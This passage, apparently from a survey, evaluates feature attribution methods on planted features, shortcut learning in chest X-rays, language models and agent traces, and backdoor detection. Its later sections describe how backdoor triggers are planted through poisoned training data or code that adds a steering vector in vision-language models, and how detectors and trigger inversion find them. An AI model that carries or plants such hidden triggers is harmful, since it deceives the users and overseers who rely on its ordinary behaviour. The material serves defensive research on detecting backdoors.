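The researchers in all these experiments knew which feature to look for, but people who use attributions to check a model often don't. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs of birds placed on a background of sky and dogs placed on a bamboo forest. The network could then tell empty sky from empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

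Most attribution methods highlighted the background, but their scores depended on how the correct map was defined. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in the ROAR experiments, scored only 0.06 and 0.08 for similarity to a map that marked the whole background equally. They scored 0.89 and 0.98 against a second map, which weighted the background by the method's own attributions for a picture without an animal.

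Zhou and colleagues object to both maps. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate with only the animals visible. A correct attribution might therefore assign some importance to the animals.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to imagine testing dog-breed classifiers for a company. The participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend selling each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty model highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected models with mislabelled training data or partly random weights more firmly, mainly because the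 predicted breeds were wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, distinguished clues the user already suspects from clues the user doesn't. In one task, networks estimated a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one age group. They counted a network as relying on a clue only if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that age group more than 85% of the time. This tested the network's behaviour directly, which the bird and dog experiment did not do for images containing animals.

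All four attribution methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the user knew to look for it. For images without the tag, the maps gave no sign that the network had learned to rely on one, because an attribution explains one output for one input and cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. The maps from faulty and sound networks differed somewhat, but two noisy maps also differ, and a user with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

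None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the user knew about it. A heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not what it responds to in those parts. If the map highlights the background, the network might be responding to blur, colour or an object there. Some clues have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture network, studied by Badgeley and colleagues, that relied on which type of scanner had produced the image.

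False alarms were also common. A test on a dog-breed task compared the maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For integrated gradients, the similarity was 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it ignored it, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the network used it. On the hand X-rays, the gap was wider (0.67 versus 0.46).

In a second user study, with 200 participants, the researchers told some people about the possible clues and left others uninformed. These are the median ratings for recommending a model, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

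| Participants saw | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The heat maps made uninformed participants slightly more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Informed participants with heat maps gave the same median ratings as uninformed ones, so knowing about the possible clues didn't lead them to reject it either. Only informed participants with concept scores clearly rejected it. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a named property, such as the presence of a tag, so somebody has to suggest the property first.

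*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown clues after all. It proposes a single measure for all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used different measures for heat maps and concept scores, which makes the results for the two hard to compare. But a measurable difference between explanations doesn't help a user who cannot see it or doesn't know what it means.

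### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Attributions have helped expose a shortcut that nobody planted. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so any sign of an image's origin could help a network predict the label. The attribution heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

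These letters were a useful lead because they are obviously not a symptom of the disease. But the false alarms with hospital tags show that a bright marker on a heat map doesn't prove that the network relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. They tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, where performance fell sharply. They also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, and examined what it changed. Finally, they edited features such as the markers and measured the effect on the predictions.

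The external test showed that the networks depended on something that didn't carry over to other hospitals, but it didn't identify what that was. The heat maps and generated images suggested candidates, and the edits tested whether those candidates affected the output. DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test alone could miss a shortcut, because the shortcut may also work at the new hospital.

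### From small constructed models to large trained ones

A failure on a small constructed network refutes the claim that a method works on every network. Zhang and colleagues designed their test to refute such claims, and they say that passing it doesn't show that a method is faithful in general. But someone choosing a method for a large model mainly needs to know how often the same failure occurs in practice.

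The cancellation results show that hand-built networks can exaggerate a problem. The error of integrated gradients was 0.175 on the hand-built networks but only 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads a cancellation over many units, so that some stay on and pass a gradient back. When a hand-built network uses a single unit for the cancellation, the whole gradient is blocked if that unit switches off. If they are right, failures that depend on one unit may be rare in large networks, which usually have many units available for the same computation.

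Most other errors were higher on the trained networks. But those networks had not learned the intended rules perfectly, so even a faithful attribution would differ from the intended answer. The extra error may come from the network, the attribution method or both.

The same uncertainty affects their image experiments. They trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the background gave no information about the shape, about 95% of the attribution was on the shape for a convolutional network, the older standard design for images. This fell to about 50% when the background predicted the shape, so the attributions responded to the shortcut. For a transformer trained on the uninformative backgrounds, only about 70% was on the shape. The transformer may have used the background more, or the methods may describe transformers less well.

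None of these experiments involved a very large model. Lee and colleagues used image networks with one or two million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues did not test transformers. Zhou and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by training a standard 34-layer image network, but in most of their experiments, the clues were perfectly correlated with the labels. When a network combines several weak clues, as it can with real data, no accuracy threshold shows which ones it used.

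The main failure on DiFull is easier to generalise than the 69% for SHAP, because it follows from Grad-CAM's formula. Averaging gradients over positions discards where they came from, whatever the network's size. The dependence of integrated gradients on its baseline also follows from its formula. The 69% for SHAP was measured on particular networks and clues, and there is little reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

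Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method before using it to check a real model. The developer first trains other models that are guaranteed to use known features, then checks whether the method highlights those features. This tests the method on the same type of network and data as the real model, but only for features the developer thought to plant.

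## How well do attributions describe language models and agents?

The networks in the planted-feature experiments each produced one answer per input. A language model makes a prediction for every token it writes, using all the text so far to compute a probability for each entry in its vocabulary. Each prediction has its own attribution, and the features that receive scores include the model's own earlier output.

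### Influence that passes through the model's own words

Suppose the prompt for a shop's assistant contains an instruction, "Treat any refund over $100 as suspicious", and a request from a customer who wants $150 back. The model first writes a reasoning step, "This request is suspicious", and then its decision, "Refused". An attribution method might divide the credit like this:

| Text being explained | Instruction | Request | Reasoning step |
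|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Decision | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Anyone who attributes only the decision will conclude that it came mostly from the model's own reasoning. The instruction gets no credit, although the model might never have written that reasoning without the instruction. Many methods also drop the scores for generated text and report only those for the prompt, which in this case would give the request all the credit.

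Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a method called CAGE that includes the indirect routes. It multiplies the shares along each route from the prompt to the output and adds up the results. The instruction gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the request gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. If A is the full table of direct shares, the table of total influence is

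A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers the routes with that number of links.

Walker and Ewetz tested their own method, CAGE, on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured the percentage of necessary sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. For one model, CAGE raised this figure from 19% to 44% when the direct scores came from removing sentences. It did better than the direct scores in 17 of 20 such comparisons, and in all 80 deletion tests in the paper's main tables. But a model can rely more on some necessary sentences than on others, so the first test may penalise some faithful attributions.

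CAGE sets negative scores to zero before multiplying because they make the totals unstable. It can therefore miss effects that cancel, as can the positive-only rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. CAGE also rescales the scores for each piece of generated text so that they add up to 1. If the model would have written "This request is suspicious" after any prompt, the prompt would still get full credit for that step. Walker and Ewetz present the method as a simplified way to trace influence, not as a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

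*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up influence along direct and indirect routes in a similar way, for models that take both images and text. It scores each token by multiplying the influence that flows out of it by one plus the influence that flows in, so a reasoning token that passes on a lot of influence can score higher than the part of the prompt where that influence began.

### Keeping the text or writing it again

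Removal methods may also give the instruction a score of zero, because they delete it but leave "This request is suspicious" in place, so the model still refuses. To measure the instruction's full effect, a researcher would have to delete it and have the model regenerate its reasoning many times, because the model chooses tokens partly at random.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish effects within one fixed text from effects on the range of texts a model might write. Their method, AttriCoT, measures the first kind, which takes much less computation than measuring the second. It removes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and records how much less probable each later sentence becomes.

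They compared AttriCoT with the method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which had found that a few sentences, typically ones that make a plan or backtrack, have an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows. The comparison covered four reasoning models and five sets of problems in maths, science, logic and general knowledge. In a deletion test on maths word problems with one of the models, AttriCoT scored 231, the Thought Anchors method scored 196, and the best result from asking a language model to rank the sentences was 136. On logic puzzles, AttriCoT and the Thought Anchors method were nearly tied, with the latter slightly ahead for one model.

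Wei and colleagues were testing their own method, AttriCoT, and the test favours it because both measure the fall in the probability of the text the model wrote. The Thought Anchors method instead measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens.

The scores also changed over the course of the reasoning. The prompt strongly influenced the first sentences and had less influence on the following ones. Its influence then rose again, usually peaking between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models go back to the question to check an answer, but they have not yet tested this.

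Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each prompt token against the whole response at once:

score = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown)]

For the unknown token, they average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt. In the refund example, the instruction would get credit for making the reasoning step more probable, but the single score would not show that the instruction's influence passed through that step.

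They tried this on seven prompts and eight small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt gave a "Passage" about a space probe and asked when the probe was launched, and a Llama model gave a rambling answer. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, which means that other tokens would have made that answer more probable. The leading alternative would have turned the word into something like "Sentence", and with that word in the prompt instead, the model answered "The answer is 1997" and continued more coherently. The score helped the researchers find this change, but it reflected only how the token affected the probability of the original answer, not whether replacing it would lead to a better one.

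### The dispute over attention

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights are a poor guide to importance. According to a summary by Shilpika and colleagues, they found that the weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to similar predictions. For example, if a review contains "great" twice and both positions hold the same information, moving all the attention from one to the other does not change the output.

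Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that the value of attention as an explanation depends on what counts as an explanation and how researchers test it. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that attention weights don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.2 from a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2.

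Attention also complicates tests that remove words. Removing a word may change how the model attends to the remaining words, so the output can reflect both this shift and the loss of the word's content. Huang and Chan therefore propose running each test twice, once letting the model recompute its attention and once keeping the original attention weights, so that the second result mainly reflects the lost content. A word could affect the output in one test but not in the other.

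### Comparisons of newer methods

Gradients can be close to zero at the current input even when a larger change to the input would alter the output. To address this, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines a measure of how quickly the gradient changes with a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change when a token is masked. It then multiplies the result by an estimate of how much information flows from that token to the output through attention.

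The table shows some results from a comparison of HETA with nine other methods. For these results, the texts had distracting sentences between related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". The test is a form of comprehensiveness, so higher scores are better.

| Method | GPT-J, 6B | Phi-3, 14B | Llama 3.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Peering (compares hidden states) | 2.05 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
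| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| ReAgent (replaces words) | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| Attention rollout (combines attention across layers) | 0.41 | 0.39 | −1.48 |

HETA's lead is large, but Pramanik and colleagues developed HETA, and they used the uncorrected tests that can favour methods that give everything a high score. Another of their results cannot be right as described. They joined story passages to science passages that answered a question, then subtracted the share of attribution on the story from the share on the relevant science tokens. The shares add up to 1, so this difference cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA.

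Other new methods also compare well with alternatives in the papers that introduce them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) introduces a method that passes a target back from the output to the input, and reports that it was the most faithful on factual recall, reading comprehension and film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Huang and Chan found that their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on their corrected comprehensiveness test, but no method was consistently best on the corrected sufficiency test. These papers use different baselines, models and measures, so they don't establish a common ranking. In the table, the score of integrated gradients falls from 1.95 to 0.13, which also suggests that a result on one language model may be a poor guide to results on another.

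### Steering features inside the model

Most of these comparisons test only behaviour. Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) instead changed quantities inside the model in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and hope each one stands for a concept.

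Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its middle layers. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction.

Next, they took 116 features that were active often enough to study and steered them one at a time. This means that they increased a feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the output, in this case how much the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows how well the scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences, correlated with the effects of steering:

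| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Only the associations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically distinguishable from zero. So SHAP agreed moderately at best with steering on which features mattered, and not at all on whether they made the output more positive or more negative. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with random samples of 20 features, none of the associations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

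Steering tests a network's mechanism more directly than removing words does, because the researcher changes one internal quantity and keeps the sentence the same. For example, switching off an internal unit would distinguish networks A and B.

The result on direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. The probe's weights, which don't include this difference, agreed much better with steering on direction. A separate test switched features off in individual sentences. The SHAP scores for the same sentence correlated weakly but positively with the direction of the effect (0.14 for active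 features), while the averaged scores correlated negatively (−0.31).

A more basic limitation is that SHAP explained the probe, but steering tested GPT-2. A feature may help a probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. In that case, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe would not match the steering results. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

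On the neural network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the effects of steering. This is further evidence that agreement between methods doesn't show they are faithful. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create changes with a known cause. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar difference between the presence and absence of a watermark.

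### From one prediction to a whole task

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a booking system and reading the results. Each step becomes part of the input for later ones, so the problem in the refund example occurs repeatedly.

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, give the example of an airline's agent that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The statement relied on the customer's health reason for cancelling and on an insurance record that the agent had looked up much earlier. But when Tang and colleagues attributed the statement in a single pass, the highest score went to a message that confirmed the cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

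The Tokengeist method repeats the attribution. It takes up to three of the highest-scoring earlier messages, attributes each one that the agent wrote, and continues back to messages from the user or the system's instructions. If it reaches a tool's result, it moves to the agent's request that produced that result. On airline and retail conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two scoring methods. One scoring method was a plain average of all the attention weights, so attention can help find where a statement came from.

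But Tang and colleagues, who again tested their own method, compared it with answers that language models had written. Three of them reviewed a sample of 100. GPT-4.1 generated these conversations, but much smaller models did the attribution, and their attention weights cannot show what GPT-4.1 computed. In another test, the same model wrote and traced the conversations, and repeating the attribution still helped. The share of sources found rose from 31% to 89% for a Llama model. It also rose from 40% to 77% for a search for similar wording, which used no attention weights, so much of the benefit comes from following the conversation back step by step.

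In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared attribution with traces, which are logs of an agent's actions, tool calls and results. They used GPT-5 to check the traces of 50 airline tasks for six kinds of fault. The clearest sign of failure was losing track of the state of the task, for example when the agent's notes no longer matched the booking. Agents did this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes.

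They conclude that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose the failures of agents. But they applied SHAP to a small classifier, trained to predict success from the six kinds of fault, rather than to the agent's own model. SHAP ranked the agent's fit with the user's intent first and state tracking second. It could not have located the step at which a run went wrong, because the classifier's inputs contained no information about individual steps. The experiment therefore shows what is lost when six labels replace a trace, not how well attributions describe an agent's decisions.

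The trace labels have limits too, because a run can have a labelled fault and still succeed. The agent lost track of the state in 16 runs, and 6 of those succeeded. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). But a label does point to something in a particular run that a person can look up in the log.

There are better reasons to doubt that scores for one prediction can explain a failure that develops over many steps. Suppose an agent writes the wrong travel date in its notes at step 3 and cancels the wrong flight at step 12. A faithful attribution for step 12 would highlight the date in the notes. The scores would not show that the date was wrong, because the cancellation was a sensible response to the notes. Repeating the attribution could lead back to step 3, but someone would still have to compare the date with the booking. If the agent also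 failed to check whether the fare was refundable, the missing check would have produced no output to attribute.

Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attributions for single steps can be informative if they come with the available actions, the state of the task and a way to combine the steps into an account of the whole run. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) presents a method that starts from the trace instead. The method turns the trace into a step-by-step report, compares what the agent did with the information available to it, and writes a short account for the user. In the paper's own tests on two benchmarks and three agent designs, these reports matched the traces substantially better than reports from a language model that was simply asked to write them.

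Such a report can describe the trace accurately without describing the model's computation. For the cancelled flight, it could show that the agent wrote down the wrong date in step 3, but not why. An attribution for that step might highlight an old email in the agent's input. An engineer could then remove the email and rerun the step to see whether the date changed.

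## Can attributions expose a trigger planted in training?

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker usually plants it by tampering with the training data, for example by adding a small yellow square to some of the images and labelling them all "tench", a kind of fish. The network learns its ordinary task from the other images, but it also learns to associate the yellow square with the label "tench". It works normally on images without the square, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

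This looks like an ideal case for feature attribution, because the trigger is in the input and decides the output. The person who planted it also knows exactly where it is. Let M be 1 for the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 for all others, and let Δ be the picture of the trigger. Then

triggered image = (1 − M) × original image + M × Δ

and M can serve as the answer key for a heat map.

An investigator may want to locate the trigger in an input known to contain one, decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, or find an unknown trigger using only clean inputs. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a loan application has two optional boxes, t₁ and t₂, which are 1 if ticked and 0 if empty. Someone has planted a rule that adds 100 points when both are ticked:

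output = income points + 100 × ReLU(t₁ + t₂ − 1)

With an empty form as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores:

| Application | Income | First box | Second box | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes ticked | 40 | 50 | 50 | 140 |
| Both boxes empty | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The scores for the ticked form expose the trigger, but those for the empty form are the same as they would be for a model without the trigger. Plain gradients don't reveal it on the empty form either, because the ReLU unit is off, so a small change to either box has no effect. If the baseline had both boxes ticked, each empty box would score −50, but the investigator would need to know the trigger to choose that baseline.

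### Locating a trigger in an input that contains one

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven attribution methods on 36 backdoored networks that classify photographs. Half of the networks had one trigger each, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The others had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape and led to different labels. The triggers were either in the bottom-right corner or at random positions.

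For each map, the team drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with the true box around the trigger:

overlap score = area shared by both boxes / area covered by either box

They also restored the original pixels inside the detected box and measured how often the network went back to the correct label, which they call the recovering rate. As a third measure, they counted the pixels that still differed from the original image. If a 40 by 40 box surrounds a 20 by 20 trigger, the overlap score is 400/1,600 = 0.25, although restoring the pixels removes the whole trigger.

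The table shows two of the 36 cases:

| Method | Small corner square, ResNet-50: overlap | Recovering rate | Large square at random positions, VGG-16: overlap | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.26 | 56% | 0.47 | 84% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 67% | 0.58 | 82% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 100% | 0.23 | 22% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 82% | 0.70 | 91% |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | 0.50 | 93% | 0.10 | 9% |
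| Feature ablation (changing fixed groups of pixels) | 0.40 | 99% | 0.38 | 35% |
| LIME | 0.57 | 97% | 0.42 | 68% |

No method was best in every case. Occlusion and feature ablation did better when the trigger was in the corner than when it was placed randomly, because both methods divide the image into regions in advance and a randomly placed trigger may straddle several of them. In VGG-16, plain gradients highlighted only the edges of large square triggers, so restoring the highlighted area could leave enough of the square to set off the backdoor.

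LIME had the best recovering rate for 8 of the 18 networks with one trigger and 14 of the 18 with eight. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. But its average overlap score was never above 0.70, so its boxes often didn't fit the trigger closely. The recovery measures don't penalise a box for being too large. A map that highlighted the whole photograph would score almost perfectly on both, since restoring every pixel brings back the original image. The overlap score does penalise large boxes, but one stray bright spot can stretch the box across the image and lower the score of a map that is otherwise accurate.

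Trigger-based tests still have an advantage over the tests that remove pixels, because they can use the original network on the kinds of images it was trained on. Deletion tests create unfamiliar images, and ROAR trains a new network. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) make this argument for their own benchmark in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They object that Lin and colleagues did not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the changed prediction. If the network also uses something else in the photograph, a correct map should highlight that too.

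Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a network: four patches (such as a smiley or a green star), four visual styles (such as a jaguar pattern over the whole image) and four ordinary objects (such as a fork). They then ran 16 attribution methods on images containing patch triggers and measured how well each method's map correlated with the trigger's location. Most methods did not clearly beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Five methods, including plain gradients and LIME, were modestly better on average, and only occlusion beat it consistently on both networks tested.

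This part of the study involved no human participants, so it doesn't directly show whether heat maps help people discover triggers. The scoring may also be too strict for some of the patches. The green star made the network label a wallet "orangutan" but was not meant to affect other objects, so a correct map would give some credit to the wallet. That would count as an error under the answer key.

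The evidence from medicine is more encouraging, but there is much less of it. *Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays and planted a trigger of 3 by 3 black pixels. On X-rays without the trigger, the network was as accurate as one without a backdoor. For a clean X-ray, Grad-CAM highlighted the centre of the lungs. Adding the trigger to the same X-ray moved the highlighted area towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. The shift was sharper in a map from a middle layer, probably because such a small mark is a low-level feature that earlier layers detect more precisely.

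Nwadike and colleagues showed this for one X-ray at three stages of training. They could also compare the clean and triggered versions, while a radiologist would normally have only one. They did not test a trigger over a part of the lungs where disease often appears, which might produce a sensible-looking map.

Attributions can also locate triggers in text. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a score based on integrated gradients and attention was highest for "brilliant" in a clean sentence. After the researcher inserted the trigger word "entirely", most of the credit moved to that word.

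Finding the trigger doesn't explain how the model responds to it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied language models in which a trigger switches the output to another language. The study used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones affect the output. It compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two groups shared three to six heads (overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43). The backdoor therefore seems to reuse parts of the model that normally handle language, which a high attribution score for the trigger word would not reveal.

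### Checking inputs while the model is running

A defender rarely knows which inputs contain a trigger. *MISA* (2021) presents a method that first looks for attributions unlike those of clean inputs. It then copies the high-scoring features into clean images and checks whether the network gives those images the same suspicious label. The second step is important because an unusual photograph can also produce an unusual attribution map. If adding the same patch to photographs of a dog, a car and a house makes the network label them all "tench", the patch is much more likely to be a trigger. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a similar defence for text. It combines attention weights and gradients into a score for each word, flags sentences with unusual scores and neutralises the most suspicious words.

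Another option is to detect the anomaly first and use attribution only to find its cause. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues tested this on models that process images and text in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (July 2026). They put the backdoor in the model's code instead of its training data. When the trigger word appeared, the code added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in one layer, which pushed the model towards the attacker's chosen behaviour.

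Their detector measures how much activations change from each layer to the next, and raises an alert when the changes differ from those it learned from clean examples. For Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, it flagged all 500 prompts with the trigger and 2.6% of those without it. The team then attributed the detector's score to the words in the prompt. The trigger word ranked first in 499 of the 500 cases, and removing the top-ranked word cleared the alert in 491.

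For BLIP, which searches for images matching a description, the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "o". The detector flagged 92.4% of triggered searches, with a false alarm rate of 9.9%. Attribution identified the word with the Cyrillic letter in 94.0% of cases, and removing or correcting that word cleared the alert in 87.8%.

These attributions explain the detector's alert, not the model's answer. They may work so well because the alert responds directly to the change in activations that the backdoor makes. But Briglia and colleagues point out that an alert doesn't prove there is a backdoor. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a false alarm rate of 2.6% would produce about 260 false alarms for every real one, and attribution would highlight a word each time. The investigator would still have to put that word into other prompts and check whether it changed the answers.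 An attacker could also spread the change over several layers to make it harder to detect.

### Flagging a suspect model

Unlike in the loan example, attributions for clean inputs may help reveal a backdoor in a real network. Real networks learn the trigger and the ordinary task with the same weights, so planting a backdoor can leave traces in how they process clean inputs. Some detectors look for these traces. Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

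*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) used clean inputs to find internal units associated with a backdoor. On one set of image networks, the best version of its detector had an AUC of 0.89, while two earlier detectors that didn't use attributions had 0.55 and 0.50. On a second set of more varied networks, its AUC fell to about 0.75.

Both sets came from TrojAI, a research programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. The programme gave research teams clean and backdoored models, and tested the teams' detectors on unseen models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes an attribution-based detector from Boston University. The team computed attribution maps for many clean and backdoored models, using either integrated gradients or each input's value multiplied by its gradient. They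 then trained a second model to distinguish the two groups by features of these maps. The detector reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on classifiers that detect malware in PDF files.

The results depended heavily on the baseline, especially with integrated gradients. The method was also unsuited to object detection, where a model finds and labels several objects in an image, and to segmentation, where it labels every pixel. In these tasks, triggers usually don't produce clear anomalies in the attributions. A team from Purdue University still detected backdoors in object detectors, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93, by searching for the triggers directly.

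Another TrojAI team, from the research institute SRI International, examined agents that navigate a simple game world with lava. They computed gradients for game states without a trigger. In the report's example, an agent without a backdoor had negative scores that discouraged it from walking into the lava, while a backdoored agent had none. A classifier trained on such gradients to detect backdoored agents had an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a new version of the game without further tuning.

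This is good evidence that clean-input attributions can contain traces of a backdoor. But the researchers found the traces by training a second model on attributions from many models they knew to be clean or backdoored, not by looking at one map. A company that has downloaded a single model would need a similar collection to train a detector. Reese and colleagues also found that techniques for one kind of AI often failed on another, and that one object-detection round favoured trained classifiers because its models had only two designs and one dataset. An AUC of 0.99 on PDF classifiers is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would perform on an unfamiliar model. Even when such a detector correctly flags a model, it doesn't identify the trigger.

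### Finding an unknown trigger from clean inputs

Like the hospital tags in the X-ray experiments, a trigger can't show up in the map of an input that doesn't contain it. Casper and colleagues argue that no tool that relies on a fixed dataset can display a trigger missing from that dataset, and that if the trigger is present, checking the network's answers on the dataset may reveal the problem just as well.

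The alternative is to create new inputs and look for one that sets off the backdoor. In the loan example, trying all four combinations of the two boxes is enough. A photograph or a prompt has far too many possible combinations to try, so search methods often use gradients to change a clean input step by step until the output switches to a suspected target. Reese and colleagues call this trigger inversion and consider it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. It uses some of the same gradients as attribution, but to construct a trigger rather than explain an existing input.

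Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that construct or search for revealing image features. For each tool, 100 people saw its pictures and tried to pick the correct trigger from eight options. Even with the best tool, people chose correctly only 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. None of the tools worked for the style triggers. This was the part of the study that measured whether people could discover triggers, and it didn't use attribution maps.

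*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later entry beat this record. The competition also included four secret triggers, such as a carrot that made the network answer "drum". Two of the five entries identified all four. One of these entries generated image patches that fooled the network. The other measured how sensitive each answer was to a list of named concepts and compared the results with those from a network without the triggers. Style triggers remained hard to find.

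In one TrojAI round on large language models, two teams distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an AUC of 1.00. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because the number of possible prompts is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Such a trigger would also be hard to recognise in an attribution, since the credit might be spread over many ordinary words.

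### What a clean-looking map is worth

Suppose an attribution method highlights the trigger in 60% of the inputs that contain one, and never highlights anything suspicious in other inputs. An investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular input contains a trigger. If the map looks normal, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

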